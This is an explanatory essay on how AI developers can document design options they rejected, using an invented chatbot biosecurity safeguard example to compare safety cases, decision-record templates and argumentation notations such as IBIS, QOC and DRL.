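# Recording rejected design options in AI safety cases and model documentation

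## What a rejected option is and which documents could hold it

In engineering, a rejected option is a design that a developer considered but did not adopt. Engineers record these options and their reasons for rejecting them so that people who were not involved can later understand the choice. In artificial intelligence (AI), the options concern matters such as the training data, the safeguards around a model and the terms of its release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Such an explanation can raise the question of whether the developer could have built something safer. Inspecting the finished system will not answer that question, because the system contains only the design the developer adopted.

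### Decisions, options and rationale

The British government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework* (2025), guidance for the public sector, defines an architecture decision as "a choice that affects the structure, quality attributes, or behaviour of a system". The definition also works for AI if "structure" covers training data and training methods as well as code. An option counts as rejected only if somebody on the team considered it; otherwise, the team overlooked it. An outsider who finds no mention of an option in the files cannot tell whether it was rejected or overlooked.

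Rejected options are one part of design rationale. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *What is Design Rationale?* includes in the term the reasons for a decision, its justification, the alternatives considered, the trade-offs and the argument that led to the choice. A file that gives only the points in favour of the chosen design therefore holds only part of the rationale. The idea that rationale is part of a design, and not just commentary on it, dates back to at least 1992, when Perry and Wolf defined software architecture as elements, forms and rationale.

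*A documentation framework for architecture decisions* (van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard, 2011) starts from that definition but uses "rejected" for a decision that the team made and then withdrew after somebody challenged it. It calls an option that was turned down at the outset "discarded". In GIG Cymru's *architecture decision record process*, from the Welsh health service, "Rejected" marks a whole proposal that reviewers did not approve and that stays on file. An auditor who searches a repository for "rejected" may therefore find withdrawn decisions and failed proposals but miss every option that was turned down within an approved proposal. Here, "rejected option" means roughly what van Heesch and colleagues call a discarded option, but also includes postponed options.

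### An invented example

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer wants to stop its chatbot from helping anyone make a pathogen. It adopts two safeguards together. Refusal training teaches the chatbot to decline dangerous requests, and a separate model, called a classifier, screens users' messages and the chatbot's answers.

The developer rejects two other designs. The first uses refusal training alone. The second keeps both safeguards and adds a filter that removes texts on dangerous biology from the training data, so that users can extract less dangerous information from the model if the other safeguards fail. The filter would cost £6 million a year and reduce the yearly probability of a serious misuse event from 1 in 1,000 under the adopted design to 1 in 2,500. The developer values the harm from such an event at £2 billion.

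Few outsiders will ask why the developer rejected refusal training alone, since it offers less protection than the adopted design. The filter offers more protection, so a critic would look for its entry first, and the developer would probably find that entry the most awkward to write.

### Four ways to turn an option down

The developer could have rejected the same filter in four ways, and a later reader would need to treat each one differently.

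A team might have rejected a data filter because it tried the filter and saw it fail. Suppose the team trains a small model on filtered data and finds that the model can no longer help with ordinary medical questions. The team can then record the test result, and readers can ask whether the test was a good one and whether a result from a small model carries over to a large one.

The team might have judged the filter worse without testing it. In the example, nobody has built the filtered model, so the 1 in 2,500 figure is an estimate. The team can record that estimate and the reasoning behind it, and new evidence could overturn either.

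A constraint might have ruled the filter out, so that nobody needed to weigh its merits. Perhaps the company builds on a model it licenses from another firm and has no access to the training data. Van Heesch and colleagues describe a similar situation with the label "is excluded by", which links two decisions when the team cannot take one as long as the other stands. It is useful to record the constraint because the reason for the rejection no longer applies once the constraint is lifted.

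The team might also have postponed the filter until the next training run. Van Heesch and colleagues use "idea" for loose thoughts that architects do not want to lose and "tentative" for options under serious consideration, but neither label records when to reconsider the option. After a year or two and some staff changes, a postponed option with no date looks much like one rejected on its merits.

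Records often blur these differences. A sample entry in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (Barba, 2026) describes a research group's choice of a compressed format for storing large matrices and lists three rejected alternatives. Ordinary dense storage would have needed more memory than the machine had, which is a constraint. The group rejected another software library because it would have complicated the project's dependencies, which is a judgement. The third alternative, another compressed format, is described only as "simpler, but slower", so a reader cannot tell whether anyone timed the two formats or the writer relied on general knowledge. That hardly matters for a matrix format, but a reviewer assessing a safeguard against pathogens would weigh a measurement and a hunch very differently.

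### Three kinds of document

The decision record is the most obvious place for a rejected option, because it concerns a single choice. Its best-known form is the architecture decision record (ADR), which Michael Nygard introduced in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). An ADR is a text file of one or two pages that developers keep in the same repository as the code. The people who made the decision write it, in Nygard's words, "as if it is a conversation with a future developer". If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the file and marks it as superseded. Under the British framework, writers and approvers range from team leads to a council of government technology chiefs, but records are compulsory only for decisions that cross government or the public sector. Neither Nygard's format nor the framework's list of contents has a heading for alternatives, although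 Barba's sample does.

Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that ADRs have no field for the authority or rule that settled a decision, or for how others may challenge it. ADRs record a team's own choice, which the same team is free to revisit. This limit matters for safety because a decision to leave out a safeguard against pathogens affects many people outside the team.

A safety case is written from the start for outside reviewers and decision-makers. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, quotes the Ministry of Defence's definition, which is roughly a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts developers usually use to build one. A claim is a true-or-false statement about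 the system. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

For the invented chatbot, the claim might be that it gives no meaningful help to someone making a pathogen. The evidence might be that expert testers tried for a month to get past the refusals and the classifier, and failed. The argument would have to explain why their failure makes it likely that real attackers would fail too. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must specify the conditions under which it holds, and that its readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer writes the case, an independent party typically reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make a decision.

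That scheme does not oblige the developer to mention the data filter. If the argument for the adopted design succeeds, the claim stands, whatever else the developer might have done. The British duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) changes this, because a developer under that duty must justify the precautions it did not take. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of the AI safety cases written so far. It says that a safety case in older industries follows a system from the start of development until its retirement, whereas the AI versions mostly argue at the point of release that tests have found nothing wrong. It points out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made particular decisions throughout development, and that testing was only one step among many. The paper lists several choices that AI safety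 cases neglect, including changes to a model's initial training that would limit its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as the invented filter would.

The benefit of a better safety case is less certain. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are.

Model documentation is the third kind of document, and the one the public is most likely to see. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* distinguishes its common forms. A model card describes a model, a system card describes the assembled product and the conditions under which it is meant to run, and an evaluation report covers the tests. Model documentation also includes technical files for regulators, such as those that European Union law requires. The developer writes all of these. Samadi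 (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, counts system cards among the main ways leading developers publicly explain a release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* says such documents must make a release intelligible to readers including regulators, other developers, researchers and journalists.

These documents describe what exists. As Brandes observes, a model card documents a model, not any particular decision. The chatbot's system card would normally cover the classifier and its test results. Readers would not expect it to mention the filter, which was never part of the system.

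### Three readers

Auditors, successors and regulators stand to benefit if developers record rejected options, and they would have different questions about the same entry.

An auditor, an independent person or firm that checks a developer's account, wants to know whether the developer really considered the options it lists and on what evidence it rejected them. *Brain API* (2026), which describes software for controlling AI agents, lists six questions that an auditor might ask after an automated decision, including why each rejected alternative lost. An auditor could answer all six from the system's own decision records, but only two from the logs of a conventional checker, which receives one proposed action and allows or blocks it. The system's designers also chose the questions, and a machine made the decisions, so this result is weak evidence about human design work. But the gap arises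 because the conventional checker never receives the alternatives and so cannot report them, and an auditor whom the developer brings in to examine a finished design is in much the same position.

Successors are the people who take over a system and have to change it. Nygard wrote in 2011 that a newcomer who meets a puzzling decision without knowing the reasons for it can accept it blindly, even though circumstances may have changed, or reverse it blindly and perhaps undo something important. An engineer who inherits the chatbot and notices that nobody filtered the training data faces this choice. That engineer would want to know whether anyone has tried a filter and whether the reason for doing without one still holds. According to the Research Group for Applied Software Engineering at the Technical University of Munich, rationale lets later developers see which alternatives their predecessors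 evaluated and which decisions need another look.

Many successors are now AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly writes more than 80% of the new production code that the company merges (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude*, 2026). Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve the results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Anthropic has also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

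Barba calls an agent an extreme case of the reader who lacks the author's background, because it starts every session with no shared history. A human engineer needs to learn only once why the team dropped the filter, but an agent needs the reason in writing each time. The reason must also be correct. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an architecture document made a language model's code conform better to the intended design, and concludes that such guidance helps only if it is right. It also cites an argument that agents already make architectural decisions that nobody reviews, which would mean that they reject options themselves as well as read about rejected ones. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus-group study, software architects let AI generate their ADRs but insisted on human judgement for the rationale.

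How much each reader needs from a decision record is partly guesswork. Van Heesch and colleagues listed 23 questions that people bring to decision records and matched them to typical readers. The three researchers based the matching on their own view of what each role usually does, not on a survey of people in those roles. They assigned 16 questions to reviewers and two to new project members: what the rationale for a decision was, and in what order the team made its decisions. None of the 23 is explicitly about which alternatives were rejected, though the rationale question would cover that.

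A regulator is a public authority that can set conditions on a system or keep it off the market. Lee and colleagues expect regulators to use safety cases to check, before approval, that a system complies with the rules and that the developer can defend it. A regulator would want to know whether a safer design was available and whether the developer had a good enough reason to reject it. Brandes uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which fits this relationship. One party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. To judge the decision to leave out the filter, the regulator would need the filter's price, the two probabilities, the value the developer put on the harm, and an explanation of where each number came from. It could judge whether the classifier works from the classifier's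 test results alone, but not whether the developer should have added the filter.

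## Mapping the options and arguments behind a decision

A short paragraph can explain why a developer rejected a data filter, but if the people involved disagreed, it can also hide the disagreement and leave a reader unable to tell which objection answered which argument. With an argumentation-based notation, the team keeps the disagreement visible by breaking its discussion into labelled pieces, such as a question, a possible answer or an argument against that answer, and linking them in a diagram. *Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Stumpf, 1997) compares the best-known notations: issue-based information systems (IBIS), Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), and the Decision Representation Language (DRL). All three are more than thirty years old, and the evidence about them comes mostly from planning, architecture and software design.

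### IBIS: the decision as a debate

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel introduced IBIS in 1970 as a method that people could follow with or without a computer. They intended it for government agencies, committees and planning groups, according to a passage of theirs quoted on the blog Eight to Late (2014). Rittel, whose field was public policy, called the problems such groups face "wicked". The participants cannot agree on what the problem is, solutions are better or worse but never simply correct, and the group has no rule for when to stop. Deciding how much protection a chatbot needs against misuse by someone making a pathogen is a wicked problem.

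A group using IBIS first writes down a question, called an issue. Each proposed answer is a position, and each statement for or against a position is an argument. The group resolves the issue by deciding which positions to accept and which to reject, as Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) explain in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*.

In 1988 Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman described gIBIS, a program that displays the debate as a graph. It adds a node type called "other", for material such as code, and has nine types of link. A position "responds to" an issue, and an argument "supports" or "objects to" a position. Other links show, for example, that an issue questions an earlier statement or replaces another issue. A user has to give each new node a type and attach it to something already on the graph, so a person who thinks of a solution first must frame the issue before entering the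 solution.

The following outline shows the invented chatbot decision in IBIS form. The £1.2 million is the reduction in yearly risk multiplied by £2 billion, which is what the developer values the harm at.

```
ISSUE 1: How should we stop the chatbot helping someone make a pathogen?

  POSITION A: Refusal training alone  [rejected]
    objects to A: Anyone who gets past the refusals meets no other barrier.

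  POSITION B: Refusal training and a classifier  [adopted]
    supports B: The classifier catches some requests that the refusals miss.

  POSITION C: Both safeguards and a filter on the training data  [rejected]
    supports C: It cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500.
      ISSUE 2, questions this argument: Can we trust 1 in 2,500 when
      nobody has built the filtered model?
        POSITION D: Use the estimate for now.
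        POSITION E: Train a small filtered model first.
    objects to C: It costs £6 million a year and avoids about
                  £1.2 million a year of expected harm.
```

A rejected option in IBIS is a position that the group did not accept. It stays on the map beside the accepted one, with the best argument in its favour. The map also shows that somebody doubted the 1 in 2,500 estimate and that the group never settled the matter. A prose summary by the person who won the argument might well leave out this unresolved doubt.

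The labels in square brackets are not part of IBIS. Stumpf points out that the notation has no definitive way to show that a group has reached agreement, so without the labels a reader would have to guess which position the group chose. A later tool called Compendium adds a "decision" node for this purpose.

IBIS also has no separate place for criteria. Cost appears in the outline only because somebody used it as an argument against the filter, and nothing prompts the team to ask what the classifier costs. Fischer and colleagues point out that IBIS has no link for showing that the answer to one question depends on the answer to another, as it often does. IBIS also omits questions that nobody debates. If the developer licensed its model from another firm, everyone on the team would know that they could not filter the training data, so they might never record the fact that ruled out the filter.

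Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, designed a variant of IBIS to close these gaps. In his Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), every design question counts as an issue, whether or not anyone argues about it. PHI replaces all of IBIS's links between issues with one relation. Issue A "serves" issue B if the answer to A influences the answer to B. For example, "Do we control the training data?" would serve "Should we filter it?" If the licence later changed, an engineer could follow the link to find the decision to reconsider.

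### QOC: the decision as a comparison

Allan MacLean and colleagues published QOC (Questions, Options, and Criteria) in 1991. A team writes a question, lists several options that would answer it, and assesses each option against stated criteria, using a positive link where the option satisfies a criterion and a negative link where it does not. The team can support each assessment with arguments, which may cite data or theory, and an option can raise a further question. The team builds this structure alongside the design. The structure shows the logic of the choice but not who said what and when.

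A QOC diagram normally shows the links as lines, but a table can hold the same information. The question is again how to stop the chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen. The last criterion is new, and nobody has yet assessed the filter against it.

| Criterion | Refusal training alone | Refusal training and classifier (adopted) | Both safeguards and data filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the risk of serious misuse low | − | + | + |
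| Still protects if users defeat the other safeguards | − | − | + |
| Adds little to yearly costs | + | + | − |
| Leaves ordinary medical answers intact | + | + | |

In QOC a rejected option is a column that the team did not choose. The team rejected the filter because of its cost, and the table shows that the adopted design is worse on the second criterion. An auditor can check that the team applied the same tests to every option. The empty cell is also useful because it shows that something is missing, whereas nobody had raised medical answers in the IBIS outline and nothing there showed the omission.

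The table shows less clearly how much each assessment matters. The adopted design and the filter both get a plus for keeping risk low, although the filter would reduce the remaining risk by 60%, a figure the team has to put in an attached argument. Counting the plus signs would be a mistake, since refusal training alone and the filter have two each, even though refusal training alone offers the least protection and the filter offers the most. Stumpf notes that QOC is not meant to produce a choice by adding up assessments. The reader still needs a sentence explaining why cost outweighed the extra protection.

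Explicit criteria help most when priorities change. Stumpf tests all the notations on a beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks began designing in 1974, recording his reasons as he went. Brooks chose casement windows to catch the sea breeze. After the house was finished, he found that their steel fittings were liable to corrode in the salt air, and low maintenance, at first a minor aim, became one of his main criteria. Someone using QOC could add that criterion and test every option against it, but in practice they may not. Stumpf describes a study in which two professional designers used QOC to critique a fast cash machine and did not revisit their options when the criteria changed. This may be partly because they were asked to assess an existing design, which gave them little reason to rethink the problem.

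QOC is also weak at connecting decisions. A team applies its criteria to one question at a time, and readers of a large diagram have trouble seeing how a choice about training data affects a later choice about the classifier.

### DRL: arguing about each assessment

Jintae Lee and Kum-Yew Lai's DRL, also from 1991, represents assessments in more detail. Its main parts are a decision problem, the alternatives that might solve it, the goals a solution should meet, and claims. The link between an alternative and a goal is a claim that the alternative "achieves" the goal, which other claims can support or deny.

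For the chatbot, one such claim would be that the data filter achieves the goal of reducing serious misuse. A supporting claim might be that users could not extract as much dangerous information from a filtered model, and an opposing claim might be that nobody has tested the 1 in 2,500 estimate. Each claim has a plausibility (how likely it is to be true) and a degree (how far it is true). A program called SIBYL combines these values and displays the alternatives and goals in a matrix.

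In DRL, a rejected option is an alternative that did worse against the goals, with the disputed claims still attached. A reader can therefore tell whether the filter scored badly because its claimed benefit was implausible or because everyone believed the estimate but thought the benefit small. The two cases look alike in a QOC table, but an experiment might reverse the rejection in the first and would change little in the second.

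The one serious flaw Stumpf finds in DRL is that it has only positive links between alternatives and goals, so a missing link could mean that an alternative either has no effect on a goal or harms it. A team could deny the claim that the filter achieves the goal of good medical answers, but this would not clearly record that the filter makes those answers worse. DRL also doesn't help users think of alternatives, and its networks grow so complex that users depend heavily on software. For most AI teams, the extra detail probably doesn't justify this complexity.

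Like ADRs, IBIS and QOC have no place to record the authority that settled a decision. Brandes finds that they also have no place to record the decision's scope or what it does not establish. The chatbot map, for example, records a debate about one safeguard for one system. Without a note on scope, someone might later cite it as showing that data filters are not worth the money anywhere in the company.

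### What happened in use

Between 1970 and 1980, project teams built IBIS systems for the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities, the West German parliament and other public bodies. According to Fischer and colleagues, none got past the pilot stage, and each served its design task inadequately. Most of these projects were well funded, so the researchers suspected the method itself or the way people were implementing it.

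PHI did better in one trial. In 1984 its developers hired an American physician to work full-time for three months with MIKROPLIS, a program they had written for the method. In 11 weeks he produced a map of health care policy equivalent to 500 single-spaced pages, and he believed he could not have done so with other methods. But he had been hired to make the map. Many people who wanted to design something other than a map decided that the extra work outweighed its immediate benefits.

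The best-known industrial trial took place at the computer company NCR, where Conklin and K. C. Burgess Yakemovic studied a software project that used IBIS. The team kept its record in indented text, much like the outline above, which suggests that elaborate graphics are not essential. Buckingham Shum, in *Negotiating the Construction and Reconstruction of Organisational Memories*, counts the project among the most significant case studies of design rationale. Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003), in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, call it only a limited success. That assessment deserves some weight because Conklin helped run the trial and had reason to present it favourably.

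Encouraged by the trial, Conklin and others launched a commercial tool, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. A few organisations used it on a large scale for extended periods, but it did not last on the market. In 1994 Simon Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond surveyed the field and found weak evidence that such systems were usable or useful, given how much effort had gone into building them. The NCR project is still encouraging, but one project is not enough to show that a typical team would benefit.

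### The interruption problem

The most persistent objection is that people cannot design and classify their thoughts at the same time. McCall saw this in 1985 in two undergraduate design studios of about 20 students each. The students had to design a neighbourhood shopping centre and record their reasoning in PHI. They managed well while discussing requirements, but once they began drawing the buildings, it became practically impossible to get them to record anything.

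To test whether the instructor or the project was at fault, McCall then asked two students to document a housing studio under a different teacher, without telling them what he suspected. They produced 175 pages about the work of a five-person group, but the record again stopped shortly after the group started giving the buildings a form. Next, McCall videotaped student designers thinking aloud and compared parts of one student's work with PHI sentence by sentence. The student's reasoning matched the notation closely. This surprised the student, who had said beforehand that he could not think that way while designing.

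Fischer and colleagues conclude that designers weigh options and arguments as they work but cannot watch themselves doing it. They compare this to a pianist trying to watch their own fingers. The studies were small and informal, and the participants were architecture students. The negative results still have some credibility because the researchers had developed the method themselves and had hoped for positive ones.

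*Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes the extra work more exactly, summarising a video study of software designers who were learning QOC on paper. The designers had to separate ideas that arrived together, decide what type each one was, give it a short name and link it to the rest. Suppose an engineer on the chatbot team remarks, "The filter would probably help, but six million is a lot to spend on a guess." To record that in QOC, somebody has to identify an option, a positive assessment, a negative assessment and a doubt about the evidence, and the conversation may have moved on before they finish.

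This burden could also distort the record. Stumpf cites a report by Conklin and Begeman that gIBIS users often discussed and structured uncontroversial matters more fully than controversial and important ones. A map might have forty nodes on the wording of refusals and only three on the pathogen filter, so an auditor should not take a detailed map as a sign that the team dealt thoroughly with its hardest choice.

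### Facilitators and later structuring

Conklin, Buckingham Shum and their colleagues responded by having a trained facilitator do the mapping. In their Compendium approach, the facilitator builds the map during a meeting, projects it for everyone to see, and checks with the participants that each entry reflects what they meant. The participants need to learn very little, and they benefit immediately because they can see that the group has registered their point.

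Using a facilitator shifts the effort to somebody better prepared for it. Conklin and colleagues compare learning to map with becoming fluent in a new language, and Buckingham Shum and colleagues accept that producing useful rationale always takes effort. A facilitator also solves the problem mainly for meetings. McCall's students fell silent when they began the detailed work, and an AI developer cannot put a facilitator beside every engineer adjusting a classifier.

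Teams can also take rough notes first and sort them later. Stumpf suggests letting people enter thoughts without classifying them, as in brainstorming, and Conklin and colleagues let teams add structure gradually over a project. However, people who already know the outcome may make the reasons seem neater than they were. Fischer and colleagues consider some reconstruction unavoidable, because designers make certain decisions without conscious deliberation. A team can at least mark which entries it wrote at the time and which it added later.

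In 2005 Buckingham Shum and colleagues considered it very challenging to extract useful content from meeting recordings automatically. Language models can now turn a transcript into a draft IBIS outline in minutes, which removes much of the sorting and naming. The old estimates of effort therefore look too high for teams that record their meetings. People who attended still have to check the draft, because a model may include a sensible argument that nobody made.

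### Which AI decisions deserve a map

Mapping makes most sense when many people have a stake in a decision, they disagree, and several criteria conflict. The pathogen filter fits this description because biosecurity specialists, training engineers, product managers and finance staff would each bring different information, and the developer might have to defend the outcome to outsiders. Decisions about whether to release a model's weights, or to let an agent act without human approval, are similar.

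Most design decisions do not need a map. If one engineer chooses a file format, or if a licence rules an option out, a sentence or two will preserve the reason. Mapping separate, competing options is also a poor fit when designers are developing one complex option in depth, as Buckingham Shum (1995) found. A team that spends six weeks improving its classifier would do better to map the choice of safeguards at the start and return to the map if the work produces a real alternative.

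If a team does draw a map, IBIS suits the meeting because people can raise issues and objections before they agree on what matters. Once the positions are clear, QOC is better for comparing them, since the team has to judge the rejected options and the favourite by the same criteria. Developers that face similar choices at every release could also reuse their questions, as Compendium users do with templates.

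The map is most likely to be worth the effort if circumstances change. Buckingham Shum describes an imaginary team that rejects several ideas in June, finds in September that they have become valid, and retrieves the June map as its starting point. Similarly, if data filtering became ten times cheaper, at £600,000 a year, the main objection on the map would no longer hold, because the filter would cost half the expected harm it avoids. An engineer would find that objection quickly only if the short record of the decision, usually an ADR, linked to the map.

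## Writing a decision record for an AI system

An ADR records the outcome of a design debate in a page or two, and a team can write one without a facilitator or special software. To do so, the team picks a decision that deserves a record, lists the options, explains each rejection, states what would lead it to reconsider, sets the record's status, and links the evidence.

It helps to start writing the record before the decision is final. Fowler (2026) argues in *Architecture Decision Record* that drafting a record brings out disagreements that people then have to discuss, and that this may be worth more than the finished document. Red Hat suggests putting the draft in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues comment on before it joins the repository. The comments also preserve who objected and when.

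### Choosing which decisions to record

Under Nygard's test, a decision deserves a record if it affects a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or general qualities such as speed and security. Each training experiment arguably changes an AI system's construction technique, so a team that runs hundreds of experiments would have to write hundreds of records, too many for anyone to read.

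In *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled*, the software architect Olaf Zimmermann (2022) lists seven signs that a decision is significant: business value or risk, a stakeholder's concern, the level of quality required, external dependencies, effects that cut across the system, being the first of its kind, and past trouble. The focus group in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* agreed on a simpler measure, criticality, which combines uncertainty with how hard the decision would be to change later. The group used it to decide how closely people should supervise AI agents, but it also works for choosing what to record. A bad learning rate (the setting that controls how much a model changes at each step of training) can be fixed with one more run. Adding the pathogen filter after release would mean training the chatbot again from the start, and nobody knows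 how much risk it would remove.

A team should record a decision when it is uncertain and hard to reverse, or when the team rejects an option it believes is safer. The second condition covers safety decisions that are easy to reverse. Suppose the classifier gives each message a danger score and blocks messages above a threshold. Engineers can change the threshold in a minute, but a lower one would stop more dangerous requests, so a decision not to lower it should be recorded.

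Smaller decisions can go in a table. Microsoft's *Decision Log* gives each decision one row, with columns for the alternatives considered, two or three sentences of reasoning, the person who decided and a link to a full record if there is one. Individual runs can stay in the experiment tracker, the software that stores each run's settings and results.

Failed trials often belong together in one record. Suppose the chatbot team spends six weeks on its classifier and runs 240 experiments. (These figures are invented too.) The adopted version misses 4% of dangerous test requests and blocks 1% of harmless medical questions. It came from 150 runs that only tuned settings, and those runs need no record of their own. The other 90 tried three different ideas, which fit in a single record on how to train the classifier:

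| Option not adopted | Runs | Best result | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller, cheaper classifier | 60 | Missed 9% of dangerous requests | Tested and rejected |
| Training only on examples written by AI | 28 | Blocked 6% of harmless medical questions | Tested and rejected |
| A classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity | 2 | None, because both runs crashed | Postponed to the next release |

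Trials can share a row if they tested the same idea and failed for the same reason. The row should still show the number of runs, because sixty attempts are reasonable evidence against an idea and two crashes are hardly any. The best result is more useful than the average because it better shows whether the idea could have worked. However, the best result is partly luck, and more runs give more chances of a lucky one. The adopted classifier had 150 runs and the smaller one had 60, so the team should test both again on fresh examples before it records the comparison.

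### Listing the options and explaining why they lost

Zimmermann advises teams to list only options that could solve the problem, and to describe them at the same level of abstraction. He has seen records that compare a technology with a product. An AI team would make the same mistake by comparing "data filtering" with version 3 of its classifier. A reader could not tell whether the team had rejected every possible filter or only a specific one.

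The list need not be exhaustive, but it should include the options an informed critic would raise first, which for a safeguard will usually be safer than the one chosen. Slab's *Architecture decision description*, which reproduces a template from the bank Capital One, warns that a reviewer who asks "Did you think about...?" can damage confidence in a team's other decisions too.

Every rejected option needs its own reason. UKHSA's *ADR Template*, from Britain's public health agency, puts the reason on the same line as the alternative, which makes it hard to leave out. The writer can check a reason by seeing whether it also applies to the chosen option. For example, "it costs money" doesn't explain why the team rejected the filter, because the classifier they chose costs money too. A better reason is that the filter costs £6 million a year and avoids about £1.2 million of expected harm. The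 entry should also make clear whether the team tested the option, assessed it without testing, found it impossible or postponed it.

Sometimes a team wants to rule an option out for good. Philippe Kruchten's classification of architecture decisions has a category for this, the "ban decision". For example, if the chatbot's developer decides never to train on users' private conversations, that rule deserves its own record, because a line in a record about something else is easy to miss.

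### Reopening conditions, status and evidence

A template from NHS Digital, the former technology body of England's health service, includes a question about when a decision no longer applies. Fowler similarly recommends recording how confident the team is and which changes should make it reconsider. The conditions should be things an engineer can look up, because "if circumstances change" is too vague to help.

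Working them out can show which facts a decision really depends on. On a plain comparison of cost with expected harm, the pathogen filter becomes worthwhile if its price falls below £1.2 million a year. It also becomes worthwhile if the yearly risk under the adopted design is above 1 in 200, instead of the estimated 1 in 1,000, since removing 60% of that risk would avoid more than £6 million of expected harm. A better filter would not be enough by itself. Even one that removed the whole risk would avoid only £2 million a year. The team's doubts about the 1 in 2,500 estimate, which had their own branch on the IBIS map, therefore cannot change the outcome at today's price, whereas an error in the 1 in 1,000 estimate could. (Under the ALARP duty, which can require spending beyond break-even, the filter would qualify sooner.)

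The status shows whether the decision is proposed, accepted or superseded. Fowler holds that nobody should edit an accepted record, so a team that changes its mind writes a new one and links the old one to it. Zimmermann (2020), in *A Definition of Done for Architectural Decision Making*, lists five requirements for a finished decision: evidence, criteria, agreement, documentation and a plan for carrying out and reviewing the decision. Zimmermann (2023) later specified that the evidence must show that the chosen option will work. A team that rejects a safer option also needs evidence about that option.

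The status covers the whole record, so a postponed option needs its own review date. For decisions with no simple answer, *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (Zimmermann, 2023) suggests deciding in stages, with a short-term compromise, a medium-term solution and a long-term aim, and revisiting the record after each one. A developer could release one version without the filter and set the review date for the start of the next training run.

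Finally, the writer links to fixed versions of the test results, cost estimates and any map of the debate. A live dashboard may show different numbers a year later, and the reader won't be able to tell which ones the team saw.

### What the templates have room for

Decision record templates vary in length. Nygard's has five parts. Tyree and Akerman (2005) argued in *Architecture decisions* for documenting major decisions explicitly, and their template has 14 fields, which Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, lists in full. Markdown Any Decision Records (MADR), which Zimmermann helped create, is between the two in length. The "A" originally stood for "Architectural". According to ADR's *Markdown Any Decision Records*, the project changed the word so that people would record any important decision, which would include one about training data.

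| What the record needs | Nygard | MADR | Tyree and Akerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Context | Context and problem statement | Issue |
| Criteria and limits | Context | Decision drivers | Assumptions, constraints, related requirements, related principles |
| The options | No field | Considered options | Positions |
| Why the winner won | No separate field | Decision outcome | Argument |
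| Why each other option lost | No field | Pros and cons of the options | No separate field |
| Effects of the decision | Consequences | Consequences | Implications |
| What would reopen it | No field | More information (optional) | No field |
| Where it stands | Status | Status | Status |
| Evidence and links | No field | More information | Related decisions, related artifacts, notes |

Nygard's template has no field to remind writers to record rejected options, but they can still include them. A sample record in his format, for an app that needs data on foods, mentions the rejected idea of a local database under "context". Under "decision", it explains that using an outside service saves the team from building and maintaining one. Tyree and Akerman's template does have a field for options, and according to its guidance, the argument for the choice is probably as important as the decision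 itself. However, that guidance is about why the team selected the chosen option rather than why it rejected the others. A commenter on Wikimedia's tracker also judged this template too heavy to reuse easily.

A field for options does not guarantee that a record will give reasons for rejecting them either. JabRef's *Use Markdown Any Decision Records* records that the developers of JabRef, a program for managing references, chose MADR. They list Nygard's template, a one-sentence format called Y-statements and no format among the options. A copy of the record in Open Practice Library's *Architectural Decision Records (ADR)* gives more of their reasons, praising MADR as lean, easy to understand and actively developed. Nygard's template is lean too, so leanness cannot explain why they rejected it. Zimmermann's own sample record does better in one sentence, which rules out organising a system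 by flow of data or by flow of control because nothing about that system suggests either.

In *One Size Fits All*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) report what they believe is the first direct comparison of ADR templates. Two of the researchers first scored five templates. MADR came first with 0.900 out of 1, Nygard's came second with 0.868, and Tyree and Akerman's came fourth with 0.761. The researchers then had 33 undergraduate software engineering students document two decisions a week apart, one with each of the top two templates. The decisions were how to communicate with an outside service and which database to use. About half the students started with Nygard's template and the rest with MADR.

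This time Nygard's template had the higher median score, about 0.8 against 0.7. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the templates were equally good by this measure (p = 0.002). But the measure favours short templates. Most of the score depended on how quickly students finished, how rarely they consulted the guidance, how objective they found the template and whether they would recommend it. Only 15% was for structure, which was scored on whether the template had fields for the context, decision and consequences. MADR's options section took time to fill in but earned no credit for structure.

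The students had also discussed both decisions in earlier classes, so they did not have to investigate unfamiliar alternatives. Nobody tested whether a later reader could understand the choice from the finished records. The experiment is decent evidence that Nygard's template is quicker and more pleasant for beginners to use, but almost no evidence about which template better preserves rejected options. Some of the students' comments favour MADR on that point. One thought it explained the reasons for a decision more clearly, and another would choose it for larger projects or important presentations to leadership. For a decision that rejects a safer design, MADR is the better starting point, with a compulsory condition for reopening the decision. Nygard's format is enough for most other decisions.

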